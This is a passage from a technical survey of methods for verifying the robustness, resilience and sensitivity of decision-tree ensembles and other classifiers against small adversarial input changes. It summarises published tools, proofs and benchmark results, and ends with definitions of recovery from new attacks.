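The two undecided pieces stay in the output because no useful cut remains inside them. One contains real attacks. At (9.5, 5.5), for example, raising x1 to 10.5 changes the vote from +1 to −1. The other, where x2 runs from 4 to 5, is a false alarm. At (9.5, 4.5), raising only x1 or only x2 changes one tree's vote, and the other two trees outvote it. Raising both would change the result, but the attacker's budget doesn't allow that. The splitting rule ignores the budget and gives every feature its full permitted shift, so the altered box includes the result of raising both. The alarm would be correct against an L-infinity attacker, who can change both features.

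The ensemble analysis is sound but incomplete. Its soundness theorem assumes that the algorithm's set of possible labels for a box includes every label that occurs there, and that splitting a candidate never loses a pair of original and altered inputs that the candidate contained. If both assumptions hold, every attack that changes the ensemble's prediction remains inside some candidate after every round. The user can therefore stop at any time and count whatever is still undecided as unstable.

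Early stopping is the other source of false alarms, and it is unavoidable for large ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues do not expect a complete analysis to be practical in general, since verifying even one instance is NP-hard. In each round, their program splits only the most promising 5% of candidates, chosen first for having undergone few splits and then for having few uncertain trees.

### From boxes to a lower bound on resilience

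Resilience also requires stability on every neighbour, so the developer gets a lower bound on the resilience score by counting the robust instances whose neighbourhoods don't overlap any of the boxes. In the single-tree example with a neighbourhood of 0.3, (8, 6.4) counts because its neighbourhood stays above the unstable band from 4 to 6. The instance (8, 6.2) does not count because its neighbourhood extends down to 5.9, which is inside the band.

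Calzavara and colleagues present this as a combination of two tools, an ordinary robustness verifier for the instance and the boxes for its neighbours. The verifier seems unnecessary for the bound, because an instance belongs to its own neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood avoids every box, the classifier is stable on the instance too, and we then only need to check whether the classifier labels the instance correctly.

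Checking whether two boxes overlap is fast, because they overlap only if their intervals overlap in every feature. Describing the stable region is much harder. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* that cutting one box out of another can leave a number of pieces proportional to the number of features, and that each further cut can multiply the pieces again. They needed a description of the stable region to explain for whom a classifier is fair. They ran the resilience analysis unchanged, with an "attacker" who controls only a person's recorded sex, and then searched for short conditions that avoid all the boxes. Anyone who satisfies such a condition would get the same decision with a different entry for sex.

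### Measured resilience

The main experiments used the same four datasets and attack sizes as the resampling experiment, and 80% of each dataset was used for training. On each dataset, Calzavara and colleagues trained single trees of depth 3, 5 and 7 and ensembles of five, seven and nine trees of depth 3. They trained each model once in the standard way and once with TREANT, the algorithm that trains trees to resist attacks. For all 48 resulting models, the attacker could change one feature.

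A low lower bound could reflect either a weak model or a loose analysis, so they also computed an upper bound. They took the neighbours on which the classifier was not robust from the 100 resampled test sets and combined them into a single worst test set. Resilience cannot exceed robustness on that set, by the earlier walk argument, because the attacker in these experiments can change any feature and every neighbour keeps the label of the instance it replaces.

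The table gives the results for the trees of depth 5 and the largest ensembles. The last column shows the lower and upper bounds on resilience, or one number where the two are equal.

| Dataset and neighbourhood | Model | Training | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 0.01 | 1 tree | standard | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| | 1 tree | TREANT | 0.675 | 0.636 | 0.630 |
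| | 9 trees | standard | 0.747 | 0.656 | 0.617–0.623 |
| | 9 trees | TREANT | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.688–0.695 |
| Cod-RNA, 0.01 | 1 tree | standard | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330–0.334 |
| | 1 tree | TREANT | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.641–0.643 |
| | 9 trees | standard | 0.769 | 0.677 | 0.605–0.625 |
| | 9 trees | TREANT | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.697–0.698 |
| Breast Cancer, 0.05 | 1 tree | standard | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
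| | 1 tree | TREANT | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |
| | 9 trees | standard | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.889–0.933 |
| | 9 trees | TREANT | 0.970 | 0.956 | 0.867–0.889 |
| Sensorless, 0.03 | 1 tree | standard | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.399–0.401 |
| | 1 tree | TREANT | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| | 9 trees | standard | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.905–0.942 |
| | 9 trees | TREANT | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

The bounds are close, differing by at most 0.045 across all 48 models and by at most 0.004 for single trees. They agree to three decimal places for 20 models. On Diabetes, Calzavara and colleagues also varied the neighbourhood size from 0.01 to 0.05 for an ensemble of nine TREANT trees, and the bounds stayed within 0.02.

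They describe the true resilience of these models as unknown. They could have computed it exactly using the equivalence with a stronger attacker, but the bounds are narrow, so the results would probably have been much the same.

The standard Sensorless tree of depth 5 has the largest gap between robustness and resilience. It is robust on 93.3% of the test set, but its resilience is between 0.399 and 0.401. So for more than half of the test instances, the tree withstands every attack on the instance itself but is unstable on some neighbour. An ensemble of five standard trees on the same data has a resilience of at least 0.912, so the weakness is not inherent in the data.

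On Breast Cancer, the TREANT tree of depth 7 is more robust than the standard tree of the same depth (0.941 against 0.904) but less resilient (0.793 against 0.867). This may be because TREANT trains against one particular attacker, who here can shift a feature by up to 0.15. That attacker cannot push a training instance across a threshold slightly more than 0.15 away, but can reach the threshold from other points in a neighbourhood of 0.05. TREANT did not always improve robustness either. On Sensorless, its trees of depth 3 and 5 had a robustness of only 0.501, well below the standard trees, although its tree of depth 7 scored 0.999.

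The Breast Cancer neighbourhood is five times as wide as the Diabetes one, so drops on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

### Running times

Analyzing a single tree on the Diabetes dataset took less than a second at every depth from 3 to 15. For ensembles of depth-3 TREANT trees on the same data, the analysis used 20 threads and took seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17 trees.

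Seventeen trees of depth 3 make a small ensemble compared with the 101 trees in the large-spread voting ensembles, and Diabetes has only eight features. After preliminary runs on MNIST, which has 784 features, Calzavara and colleagues thought that size could be a serious obstacle. They argue that the computation time is easier to accept because a developer has to run the analysis only once per model and attacker. That is true if the developer needs many test sets or neighbourhood sizes, but for one test set of a few hundred instances, checking each instance separately may well be quicker.

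For the ensemble of 17 trees, the bounds on robustness and resilience rose substantially over the first 120 rounds and then levelled off, so a user who stops early may lose little. Making the attacker stronger increased computing time less than adding trees did. With 11 trees, the time rose from about 12 seconds for an attacker who can change one feature to about 40 seconds for one who can change five.

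### Enumerating every region with VoTE

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, describes VoTE, which maps the input space more directly by listing every region where the ensemble's output is constant. A separate property checker then examines the regions. To find the regions, VoTE starts with the whole input space and goes through the trees in order. It cuts the current box in two at each comparison and drops any combination of branches that leaves an empty box. After the last tree, each remaining box has one exact output.

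This list is enough to compute an exact stability map. For each pair of regions with different labels, one widens the second region by the attacker's permitted shifts and intersects it with the first. In the two-feature tree, widening the right +1 leaf by 1 along x1 and intersecting it with the left −1 leaf gives 9 < x1 ≤ 10 and 5 < x2 ≤ 8, the same box as before. If the attacker can change only some of the features, one repeats this for each set of features the attacker is allowed to change. False alarms like the one at (9.5, 4.5) then disappear.

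The number of regions limits the size of the ensembles this method can handle. In a vehicle-collision problem with six inputs, VoTE could verify robustness for ensembles of up to 25 trees with depths up to 20. On MNIST, listing all the regions worked for up to four trees of depth 10, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. With 784 features, different trees tend to test different pixels, so few combinations of branches can be ruled out as contradictory. Devos and colleagues also say the method's main limit is the exponential growth in regions.

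VoTE searches the smaller side of each cut first, because small boxes become empty sooner. In robustness checks on MNIST, this was about 5 to 12 times as fast as always searching the left side first.

Training with noise can also make a forest slower to verify. For the collision problem, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added 25 noisy copies of every training instance. The robustness of their largest random forest rose from 29.6% to 32.7%, but the time to verify it rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours. They noticed that forests trained without noise had many branches that ended early, which leaves fewer combinations to explore.

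Calzavara and colleagues start from the places where a single tree changes its vote, rather than enumerating regions. They split only the candidates that remain in doubt, so they never have to subdivide an area far from every threshold. Their method gives up exactness to avoid this work, but it still became slow at 17 trees.

A later version of VoTE, described in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021), also avoids full enumeration. Its search works much like silva's and divides a box only if the property checker's result for it is still inconclusive. It holds one path of divisions in memory at a time, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees.

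Calzavara and colleagues, citing an earlier paper on this approach, object that it lacks a soundness proof. The 2021 paper formalises the algorithm and describes it as sound and complete, on the grounds that its bounds always contain the true outputs and become exact after the last tree. The algorithm works well for checking a given neighbourhood, but it gives a yes-or-no result for one region, not a reusable map of where the ensemble is stable.

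### What boosted trees would need

Calzavara and colleagues implemented their analysis only for majority voting between two classes and left gradient-boosted trees to future work. Much of the theory also applies to boosted trees. The soundness proof for a single tree works for any finite set of leaf labels, so each score can serve as a label. The ensemble algorithm would need two changes.

First, it would need more candidates. A boosted tree's score can fall from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing sign and still bring the total below zero, so the algorithm would have to compare every pair of leaves with different scores, not only those with different signs. If the four leaves of the two-feature tree had four different scores, the number of candidates would rise from six to ten. Leaves in a trained boosted ensemble rarely share a score, so nearly every threshold the attacker can cross would produce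 candidates.

Second, the algorithm would have to replace the count of certain votes with an interval for the total score. Like silva, it could add up the trees' lowest scores on a box to get the lower end of the interval, and their highest scores to get the upper end. If the whole interval lies on one side of the cut-off, the prediction on that box is certain. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani proved that such intervals always contain the true total, as the ensemble's soundness theorem requires.

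In the earlier two-tree boosted ensemble, for example, with thresholds at 4 and 5, an attacker who can shift x by up to 1 produces four candidates, one in each direction across each threshold. The trees' outputs sum to 0.2 for x between 3 and 4, 2.7 between 4 and 5, and 0.5 between 5 and 6. The sum is positive on both boxes of every candidate, so the algorithm would discard all four and conclude that the ensemble is stable on every input.

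The harder problem is that the intervals are imprecise on larger boxes. Each tree may reach its lowest score at a different input, and the interval becomes too wide to show whether a property holds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani encountered this problem when they checked that predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. For random forests, the intervals were enough to prove this within a fraction of a second, since an average of probabilities is always a probability. For boosted ensembles, the intervals were too wide, and VoTE had to enumerate regions. That took nearly two and a half hours for 25 trees of depth 15 on the collision data and was infeasible on MNIST. A tighter bound for each box, such as the one from the search-based verifier Veritas, might reduce the number of splits but would require more computation per box.

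Nobody seems to have published this extension. The closest later work, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026), counts regions instead of mapping them. It divides the input space of a boosted ensemble into a grid, using all of the ensemble's thresholds. It defines a region as sensitive if changing only certain chosen features, and crossing at most a set number of thresholds, can move the total score by more than a set amount. In the paper's small example, two features with two thresholds each give nine regions, two of which are sensitive.

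The XCount tool estimates the number of sensitive regions by random sampling. In the experiments, the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. The test problems came from ten datasets and used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with depths of 3 to 6. The largest ensembles had far more trees than those in the resilience experiments, which had at most 17. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of the 3,194 problems, and the best alternative solved 721.

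Such a count cannot replace a resilience score. It does not show whether a given neighbourhood is free of unstable inputs, and it measures an attack by the number of thresholds crossed, regardless of the distance between them. It also gives every region the same weight, even if no real instance falls there. For example, in the fairness experiments by Calzavara and colleagues, the boxes for a forest of five trees on Adult, a dataset common in fairness research, contained about 35% of 100,000 random inputs but only 0.3% of the people in the test set.

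## Guarantees over the whole input space

The stability map of the two-feature tree has an unstable strip along every border between a +1 area and a −1 area. No training method can remove such strips from a classifier that gives more than one answer, as long as the attacker can make small changes to every feature. This follows from the earlier walk argument, since on any walk between two inputs with different answers, in steps the attacker can make, some step must change the answer, and the classifier is unstable where that step begins. On a walk from (12, 7) to (12, 9) in steps of 1, the tree predicts +1 at (12, 8) and −1 at (12, 9), so it is unstable at (12, 8).

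Instability at a border can be correct behaviour. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a university that admits applicants above a cut-off grade. Even if the classifier follows this rule perfectly, two applicants with nearly equal grades can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. A guarantee for the whole input space therefore has to require less than stability everywhere. Researchers have allowed the classifier to give no answer near borders, restricted which features the attacker may change, and looked for a kind of instability that is harder to justify.

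### Refusing to answer near a border

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add a "no answer" output to a neural network. They call a model globally robust at distance ε if no two inputs within ε of each other get different answers, counting a refusal as compatible with any answer. The model can therefore meet this condition by refusing to answer in a strip along each decision boundary.

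A refusal is also an output, so the walk argument still applies, and an attacker can turn some answers into refusals. But no single attack can turn an answer into a different answer.

The same construction works for trees. The stability analysis by Calzavara and colleagues returns boxes that contain every unstable input. A developer can return the ensemble's prediction outside the boxes and no prediction inside them. For example, if the attacker can change one feature of the two-feature tree by up to 1 and x1 is well below 10, the tree would return no prediction when x2 is above 4 and at most 6.

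A narrower strip is enough for global robustness. Leino and colleagues prove that a model only has to refuse within ε/2 of a border, because two inputs with different answers then lie more than ε apart. The tree then refuses only when x2 is above 4.5 and at most 5.5. If an attacker lowers x2 from 5.6 to 4.6, the output changes from −1 to a refusal.

However, the narrow strip lets an attacker turn a refusal into a wrong answer. Suppose the tree's own prediction at x2 = 4.8, which is +1, is correct. With the narrow strip, the tree refuses to answer there, but an attacker can raise x2 to 5.6 and get the wrong answer, −1. The full strip prevents this because the attacker can raise x2 only to 5.8, where the tree still refuses.

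This works for any attacker who can undo any change they make. With the full strip, the ensemble answers on an altered input only if it is stable there. Since the attacker could get from the altered input back to the original, any answer the ensemble gives on the altered input must match its own prediction for the original. A fraud detector probably needs this stronger guarantee.

### What refusals cost

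With the full strip, the classifier withholds a correct answer on a share of test instances equal to its accuracy minus its robustness. In the resilience experiments, the ensemble of nine TREANT trees on Cod-RNA had an accuracy of 0.750 and a robustness of 0.714, so it would withhold a correct answer on 3.6% of the test set. A single standard tree of depth 5 on the same data had an accuracy of 0.874 but a robustness of 0.433, so it would withhold one on 44.1%.

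These figures assume an exact verifier. The boxes for an ensemble can include false alarms, which would lead to more refusals. The classifier would also refuse some instances that it would otherwise misclassify, which is a benefit.

A developer could skip the boxes and verify each input as it arrives. This is risky for an ordinary ensemble, since some inputs take many minutes to verify and an attacker could submit them on purpose. Large-spread ensembles suit this approach better, since their exact verifier took about 4 seconds for 500 Fashion-MNIST instances. The tuned Fashion-MNIST model had 97% accuracy and 88% robustness, so it would withhold correct answers on about 9% of inputs.

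Leino and colleagues found a check for neural networks that takes much less computation. For each class i, they compute a limit K_i on how fast the class score can change as the input changes (an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant). For an attack of size ε, they add (K_i + K_j)ε to the score of each rival class i, where j is the predicted class. The network returns its prediction only if class j still has the highest score. For example, if two classes score 5 and 3 and each has a limit of 4, an attack of size 0.2 could narrow the gap of 2 by at most 1.6, so the network returns its prediction. An attack of size 0.3 could narrow it by up to 2.4, so the network abstains. This check doesn't work for trees, because a tree's score jumps at each threshold, however small the change to the input, and so has no finite K.

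Training treats a refusal as an error, so the networks learn to avoid unnecessary refusals. The table shows accuracy without refusals, the share of test images on which the network is correct and still answers, and the difference between the two.

| Dataset | Attack size (Euclidean distance) | Accuracy without refusals | Correct and answered | Correct but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
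| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the network withholds nearly a quarter of its correct answers. An ordinary network classified 85.7% of the same images correctly, but the check could not certify any of those answers.

Global robustness covers inputs that look nothing like the test set, which matters when the data change after deployment, whereas a resilience score covers only the test instances and their neighbourhoods. However, a model that always refuses to classify is globally robust but not resilient, because resilience requires a correct answer on the test instance and a stable prediction on every neighbour.

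### Limiting the influence of chosen features

An attacker cannot change a classifier's answer if doing so requires changing features outside the attacker's control. A classifier can therefore give several answers and still be stable everywhere against changes to a chosen set of features. The simplest way to achieve this is to ignore those features, but they may carry useful information, so developers often prefer to limit their influence.

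Yizheng Chen, Shiqi Wang and colleagues (2021) define several limits of this kind in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*. Each must hold for every possible input:

- Monotonicity: raising a given feature can move the score in only one direction.
- Stability: changing a given feature can move the score by at most a set amount. (This is a limit on the score, whereas "stability" elsewhere concerns the prediction.)
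- High confidence: changing a feature that is cheap to fake cannot reverse a prediction made with high confidence.
- Redundancy: changing every feature in one group of cheap features cannot reverse a confident prediction either, so the attacker has to change features from several groups.
- Small neighbourhood: a small change to all features can move the score by at most a set amount.

The last property allows changes to every feature, but it does not contradict the walk argument, because it limits the score, and a small change in the score near the cut-off can still change the prediction.

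Their training method alternates between two steps. A "booster" adds capacity to the classifier, which is an ensemble of logical rules similar to decision trees. A "fixer" then runs a verifier, which either proves the properties or returns a counterexample, a pair of inputs that violates one of them. If there is a counterexample, the fixer adds a constraint that excludes it, adjusts the classifier and runs the verifier again, repeating this process until no counterexample remains.

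They trained a detector of Twitter spam accounts that satisfied all five properties. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower and its false positive rate 0.1% higher than those of an XGBoost model that satisfied none of them. That seems a modest loss in accuracy for a proof that covers every possible account. The large-spread models described earlier also satisfied limits on the score for Twitter data, but that check covered only the test instances.

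### Sensitivity

In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) ask the simpler question of whether an ensemble is sensitive to a set of features F. It is sensitive if two inputs agree on every feature outside F but get different predictions. The two-feature tree is sensitive to x1, since it predicts −1 for (8, 6) and +1 for (12, 6).

An ensemble that is not sensitive to F is stable on every input against an attacker who can set the features in F to any value. This condition is also useful for fairness, where F might contain only a person's recorded sex.

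Ahmad and colleagues add a minimum gap p to exclude trivial cases. The estimated probability of +1 must be at least 0.5 + p for one input and at most 0.5 − p for the other. In their example of a television recommender, changing one feature moves the probability from about 25% to 67%, while changing another moves it from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Setting p to 0.2 would exclude the first pair and keep the second.

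Their tool, SensPB, searches for both inputs at once. It makes two copies of the ensemble and describes each input by a list of bits, one for each comparison in the trees. The bits for features outside F must match. Further bits record which nodes each input visits, and the two inputs' leaf scores must add up to totals on opposite sides of the gap. A solver then looks for bit values that satisfy all the constraints.

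The solver needs whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies the leaf scores by a precision factor and rounds them in the attacker's favour. If it finds no pair, the ensemble is not sensitive at that gap. If it finds one, rounding may have made the gap look slightly larger than it is. For 100 trees and a gap of 0.15, the settings in the experiments guarantee that one input in the pair has a probability of at least about 63% and the other at most about 37%, instead of 65% and 35%. The two predictions therefore always differ at these settings, and a false alarm can only overstate the gap.

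SensPB took about 15 seconds per feature on a 50-tree MNIST model. On a 100-tree model for HIGGS, it averaged 1,188 seconds and sometimes exceeded the one-hour limit. A more direct translation into logical formulas ran out of time on both models.

### Why sensitivity is hard to verify

Ahmad and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble is sensitive to given features is NP-complete, even for one feature and trees of depth 3. They take a 3-SAT formula, add a clause containing only a new variable, and build an ensemble that predicts +1 exactly when an input satisfies every clause. Setting the new variable to false makes the added clause false, so the ensemble predicts −1. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to that variable exactly when the original formula is satisfiable.

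*Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness result to trees with a single comparison each. The proof starts from subset-sum, like the earlier one for L1 attackers. With the same numbers, 3, 5 and 6, and a target of 8, each number gets a tree that contributes either that number or 0. One more tree tests a new feature and contributes −8.5 or −7.5.

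If the input selects 3 and 5, the total is −0.5 or 0.5 depending on the new feature, so the prediction changes. For any selection that does not add up to 8, both totals have the same sign. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to the new feature exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

For such small trees, robustness at one input is easy to verify against an L-infinity attacker. Every tree tests only one feature, so the verifier can find the worst value for each feature separately and add up the results. Sensitivity is harder because the verifier must also find the starting input. However, the proof requires very precise leaf scores. If the scores have only a few decimal places, a table of reachable totals, like the one for the knapsack problem, would solve the single-comparison case quickly.

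### Keeping the search near real data

A sensitive pair can consist of inputs that nobody would ever submit. Varshney and colleagues show two images that are both shapeless blobs, though an ensemble classifies one as a 3 and the other as an 8. In a more useful pair, both images look like a 3 and differ in only 20 pixels.

Their tool, SViM, uses two methods to find more realistic pairs. One prioritizes feature values that are common in the data and assumes that the features are independent. The other finds boxes that contain no training data and excludes them from the search. Using both reduced the average distance between the data and the counterexample from 0.57 to 0.17.

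Excluding boxes weakens the guarantee when the search finds nothing, because a sensitive pair could still exist in an excluded box and an attacker can choose inputs far from the training data. For a security proof, a developer should therefore run the search without exclusions and use the realistic examples to decide which faults to repair first.

SViM extends the mixed-integer program from 2016 by using the fact that, if the path to a leaf tests no feature in F, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. Such leaves contribute equally to both totals, so any difference between the totals comes from the remaining leaves. On two-class models, SViM was about five times as fast as SensPB on average and finished every test within an hour, while SensPB ran out of time on 205 tests. SViM also handles more than two classes.

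The paper's abstract gives the scale as up to 800 trees of depth 8. In the list of two-class test models, those with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, while those of depth 8 have only 60 trees.

A proof that an ensemble is not sensitive to the set of features F covers every input and unlimited changes to F, while a resilience proof covers limited changes near test instances. But even with the sensitivity proof, an attacker might change the prediction by slightly changing a feature outside F. The proof also does not guarantee accuracy, since a constant classifier is not sensitive to any feature.

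### Counting sensitive regions

One sensitive pair proves that an ensemble fails the test, but it does not show how widespread the problem is. Naik and colleagues' tool, XCount, measures this by counting sensitive regions, and it breaks the count into smaller problems.

Suppose an ensemble compares the sensitive feature with the thresholds 0.005, 0.009 and 0.073, which create four intervals. If the attacker may cross only one threshold, XCount has to compare each interval with its neighbours. Each interval determines the result of every comparison involving the sensitive feature, so XCount can remove those comparisons from the trees. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, it then subtracts one interval's version of the ensemble from the other's and finds every combination of the remaining features where the difference in score is large enough.

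Adding up the results would count some regions twice, because a middle interval has neighbours on both sides. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the regions and removes duplicates as it goes. Whenever the sample grows too large, XCount discards about half and halves the sampling rate. If the final sample has 5,000 regions at a rate of 1 in 1,024, XCount estimates a total of about 5.1 million.

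Let C be the true count and Ĉ the estimate. Naik and colleagues prove that

Pr[(1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C] ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses the permitted error ε and the permitted chance of failure δ. The experiments set both to 0.1. Where an exact counter could finish, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of the true count.

XCount solved just under half of the 3,194 benchmark problems, about twice as many as the next best tool, and its average time was a third lower when each timeout counted as an hour. These overall gains are smaller than the order-of-magnitude advantage described in the paper's introduction. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems for ensembles with more than 400 distinct comparisons.

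Counting sensitive regions can help compare models. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on the Adult dataset with increasing penalties on complexity. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of sensitive regions tended to fall. A resilience score might not have shown this difference if most of those regions contained no test instances.

The count can also overstate the danger from an attacker, because it includes any region where the score moves far enough, even if the prediction stays the same. With a required gap of 2, a move from 3 to 6 counts although both scores give a prediction of +1.

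### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues look for places where the output changes and then changes back as one feature increases. For example, if a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65, no single cut-off can explain the decisions.

Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, with x between the other two. The output f must either rise from x⁻ to x and then fall at x⁺, or fall and then rise. The magnitude of the glitch is

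min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|.

The smaller of the two jumps counts, and a shorter distance makes the magnitude larger.

The earlier two-tree boosted ensemble has a glitch. Its score is 0.2 at x = 4, 2.7 at x = 4.5 and 0.5 at x = 5.1. The smaller jump is 2.2 and the distance is 1.1, so the magnitude is 2. The prediction is +1 throughout, so an ensemble can be stable everywhere and still have a glitch in its score. If the cut-off were 1 instead of 0, the predictions would be −1, +1 and −1. Vikriti, the search tool by Chandra and colleagues, searches only for glitches that change the prediction in this way.

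They also state that a glitch requires thresholds for the same feature in two different trees. This seems too strong, because the two thresholds a glitch needs can be in the same tree. For example, a single tree that predicts −1 up to 4, +1 between 4 and 5, and −1 above 5 has a glitch. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds in different trees are more than 2k apart, so any glitch narrower than 2k must come from a single tree.

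Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Vikriti uses a mixed-integer program with three copies of the ensemble, one for each input. Chandra and colleagues report that Vikriti can handle most models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half.

Vikriti found at least one glitch in each of the 15 models in the main results. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted risk dropped and then rose again as one measure of cell shape increased slightly. Three oncologists agreed this was an anomaly.

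Many of the other glitches may be minor. The search for glitches in individual features used a minimum magnitude of 0.001, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, so two jumps of 0.001 spread over a feature's entire range count as a glitch if the first changes the prediction and the second changes it back. In 14 of the 15 models, the largest magnitude found was 0.26 or less, although some of those searches ran out of time before ruling out a larger glitch.

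### Glitches and unexpected instability

Chandra and colleagues argue that glitches are better evidence of a fault than robustness violations. In the ijcnn1 case study described earlier, the labels of nearby training instances explained only 35 of the 258 violations. They ran the same comparison on other models. The table shows ijcnn1 and three of the others, and "inconclusive" means that there was too little nearby data to judge:

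| Model | Violations explained by labels | Unexplained | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Webspam | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
| MNIST, two digits | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

*(Where the authors trained two versions of a model, the first three rows show the one trained for robustness and the last row shows the ordinary one.)*

Glitches are rarer than robustness violations, so developers have fewer cases to inspect, but the table gives little reason to search for glitches instead. The webspam model had 333 unexplained violations and no glitches, so a glitch search would have missed all of those violations. The diabetes model had 23 glitches but only two unexplained violations, so most of its glitches probably lie where training instances with different labels are close together.

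A model without glitches can still fail to be resilient. If a classifier has only one threshold, at 10, its prediction never changes back, but a small change to an input near 10 can flip it. Conversely, an ensemble can be resilient on every test instance and still have a glitch between the neighbourhoods of those instances. A global glitch search can find such a glitch if it involves changes to only one feature. Chandra and colleagues leave multi-feature glitches to future work.

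### Probabilistic guarantees

A developer who cannot search the whole input space can sample from it. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, do this for neural networks. They object that definitions of robustness that accept a small share of wrong predictions around each input need several nested tolerance levels, which are hard to justify or interpret. Their alternative, "tower robustness", uses hypothesis tests to put a statistical guarantee on an estimate of the probability of failure.

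Sampling requires only the model's predictions, so a similar test would work for any number of trees of any depth. If a developer draws 3,000 test instances at random from the data, makes a random small change to each, and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate for such changes is below about 0.1%.

A probabilistic guarantee covers random changes, but an attacker chooses the worst one. If an attack works only when each of ten features falls within a particular tenth of its permitted range, a random change has a one in ten billion chance of finding it. A verifier that ran to completion would find the attack, and an attacker who knew the thresholds might too. Probabilistic guarantees are therefore better suited to measurement noise than to deliberate evasion.

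## What it would mean to prove that a classifier recovers

An attack does not change a fixed classifier, so the same attack will work again if repeated. Recovery therefore requires a system that changes over time, such as a series of models together with the people and programs that produce them.

### Adversarial resilience

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines this property for a defence algorithm that can replace its model after deployment. Let M_t be the model in use at time t, and let K(t) be the collection of attacker sets that the attacker knows how to use by then. K(t) can only grow. L(M, K) is the error of model M when the attacker may use anything in K.

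Suppose the attacker discovers a new kind of attack at time t′. The algorithm has adversarial resilience if it meets four conditions every time this happens:

- Known attacks: L(M_t′, K(t)) ≤ δ_k for every t before t′.
- The new attack: L(M_t′, K(t′)) ≤ δ_u, where δ_u is at least as large as δ_k.
- Recovery: L(M_(t′+Δt), K(t′)) ≤ δ_k.
- Unaltered inputs: the expected error of M_t without an attack is at most δ_c at every time t.

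The three tolerances and the time limit Δt depend on the application.

L can combine several attacks in different ways. Suppose one attack fools a model on 10 of 100 instances and another fools it on 10 others. The average error over the attacks is 10%, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each instance succeeds on 20%. An attacker who applies both changes to the same instance may succeed on more. Dai and colleagues consider the last two measures more realistic for security than the average.

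If the attacker picks the best attack for each instance, L is 1 minus the robustness score for a single attacker set that merges all the sets in K. The verifiers from the earlier sections can therefore compute L on a test set.

The definition makes sense only if new attacks arrive at least Δt apart. Suppose Δt is a week and a second new attack appears one day after the first. Under the first condition, the first attack then counts as known, so the tight bound must hold for it six days before the recovery period ends.

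### Why a single model may not be enough

Dai and colleagues argue that a single model is unlikely to withstand all current and future attacks. Researchers keep finding new ways to alter images, including small spatial distortions, colour shifts and simulated weather, while most defences assume that the alteration is small in L-infinity or Euclidean distance. In a benchmark with many attack types, the best defence was robust on only 3.3% of images against its most damaging attack.

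That figure shows how weak current defences are, but it cannot rule out a better model. The argument is also stronger for images and language, where nobody can list every harmless-looking change. In tabular data, a defender may at least know which features an attacker controls.

The definition limits what the argument can prove, because no series of updates can satisfy it forever unless a single model can withstand all the attacks that will ever appear. Suppose 20 kinds of attack exist by the end of some year. Within Δt of the last discovery, the algorithm must supply a model with an error of at most δ_k against all 20. That single model would have met the tight bound from the first day if the company had been able to deploy it then.

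Updates solve a different problem, which is that nobody knows in advance which attacks the model will face. Dai and colleagues also make this point, and I think it is the better argument for their position. A defender who runs out of adequate models would have to accept a larger δ_k or remove an attack from K, perhaps because a software patch has made the attack useless, but the definition doesn't allow either change.

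### Learning from the attacks themselves

In this setting, the defender starts with a training set and some known attacks, then sees only the inputs that arrive. Dai and colleagues list several obstacles to updating a model from those inputs.

The inputs come without labels and without the originals that the attacker altered, and most robust training methods need one or the other. A detector could pass suspicious inputs to a person for labelling, but then the detector would also have to withstand attacks.

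An attacker who knows that the model updates on incoming inputs can use those updates to poison it. This can raise the error on ordinary inputs, which would break the fourth condition.

The model can also lose its robustness to old attacks while it learns about a new one, or even while it learns from ordinary inputs when no attack is happening. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, a well-known problem in training neural networks on one task after another.

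Finally, a classifier that recovers quickly must learn from few examples, because each additional example is another attack that someone has carried out. Existing robust training methods usually need many examples.

### Continual adaptive robustness

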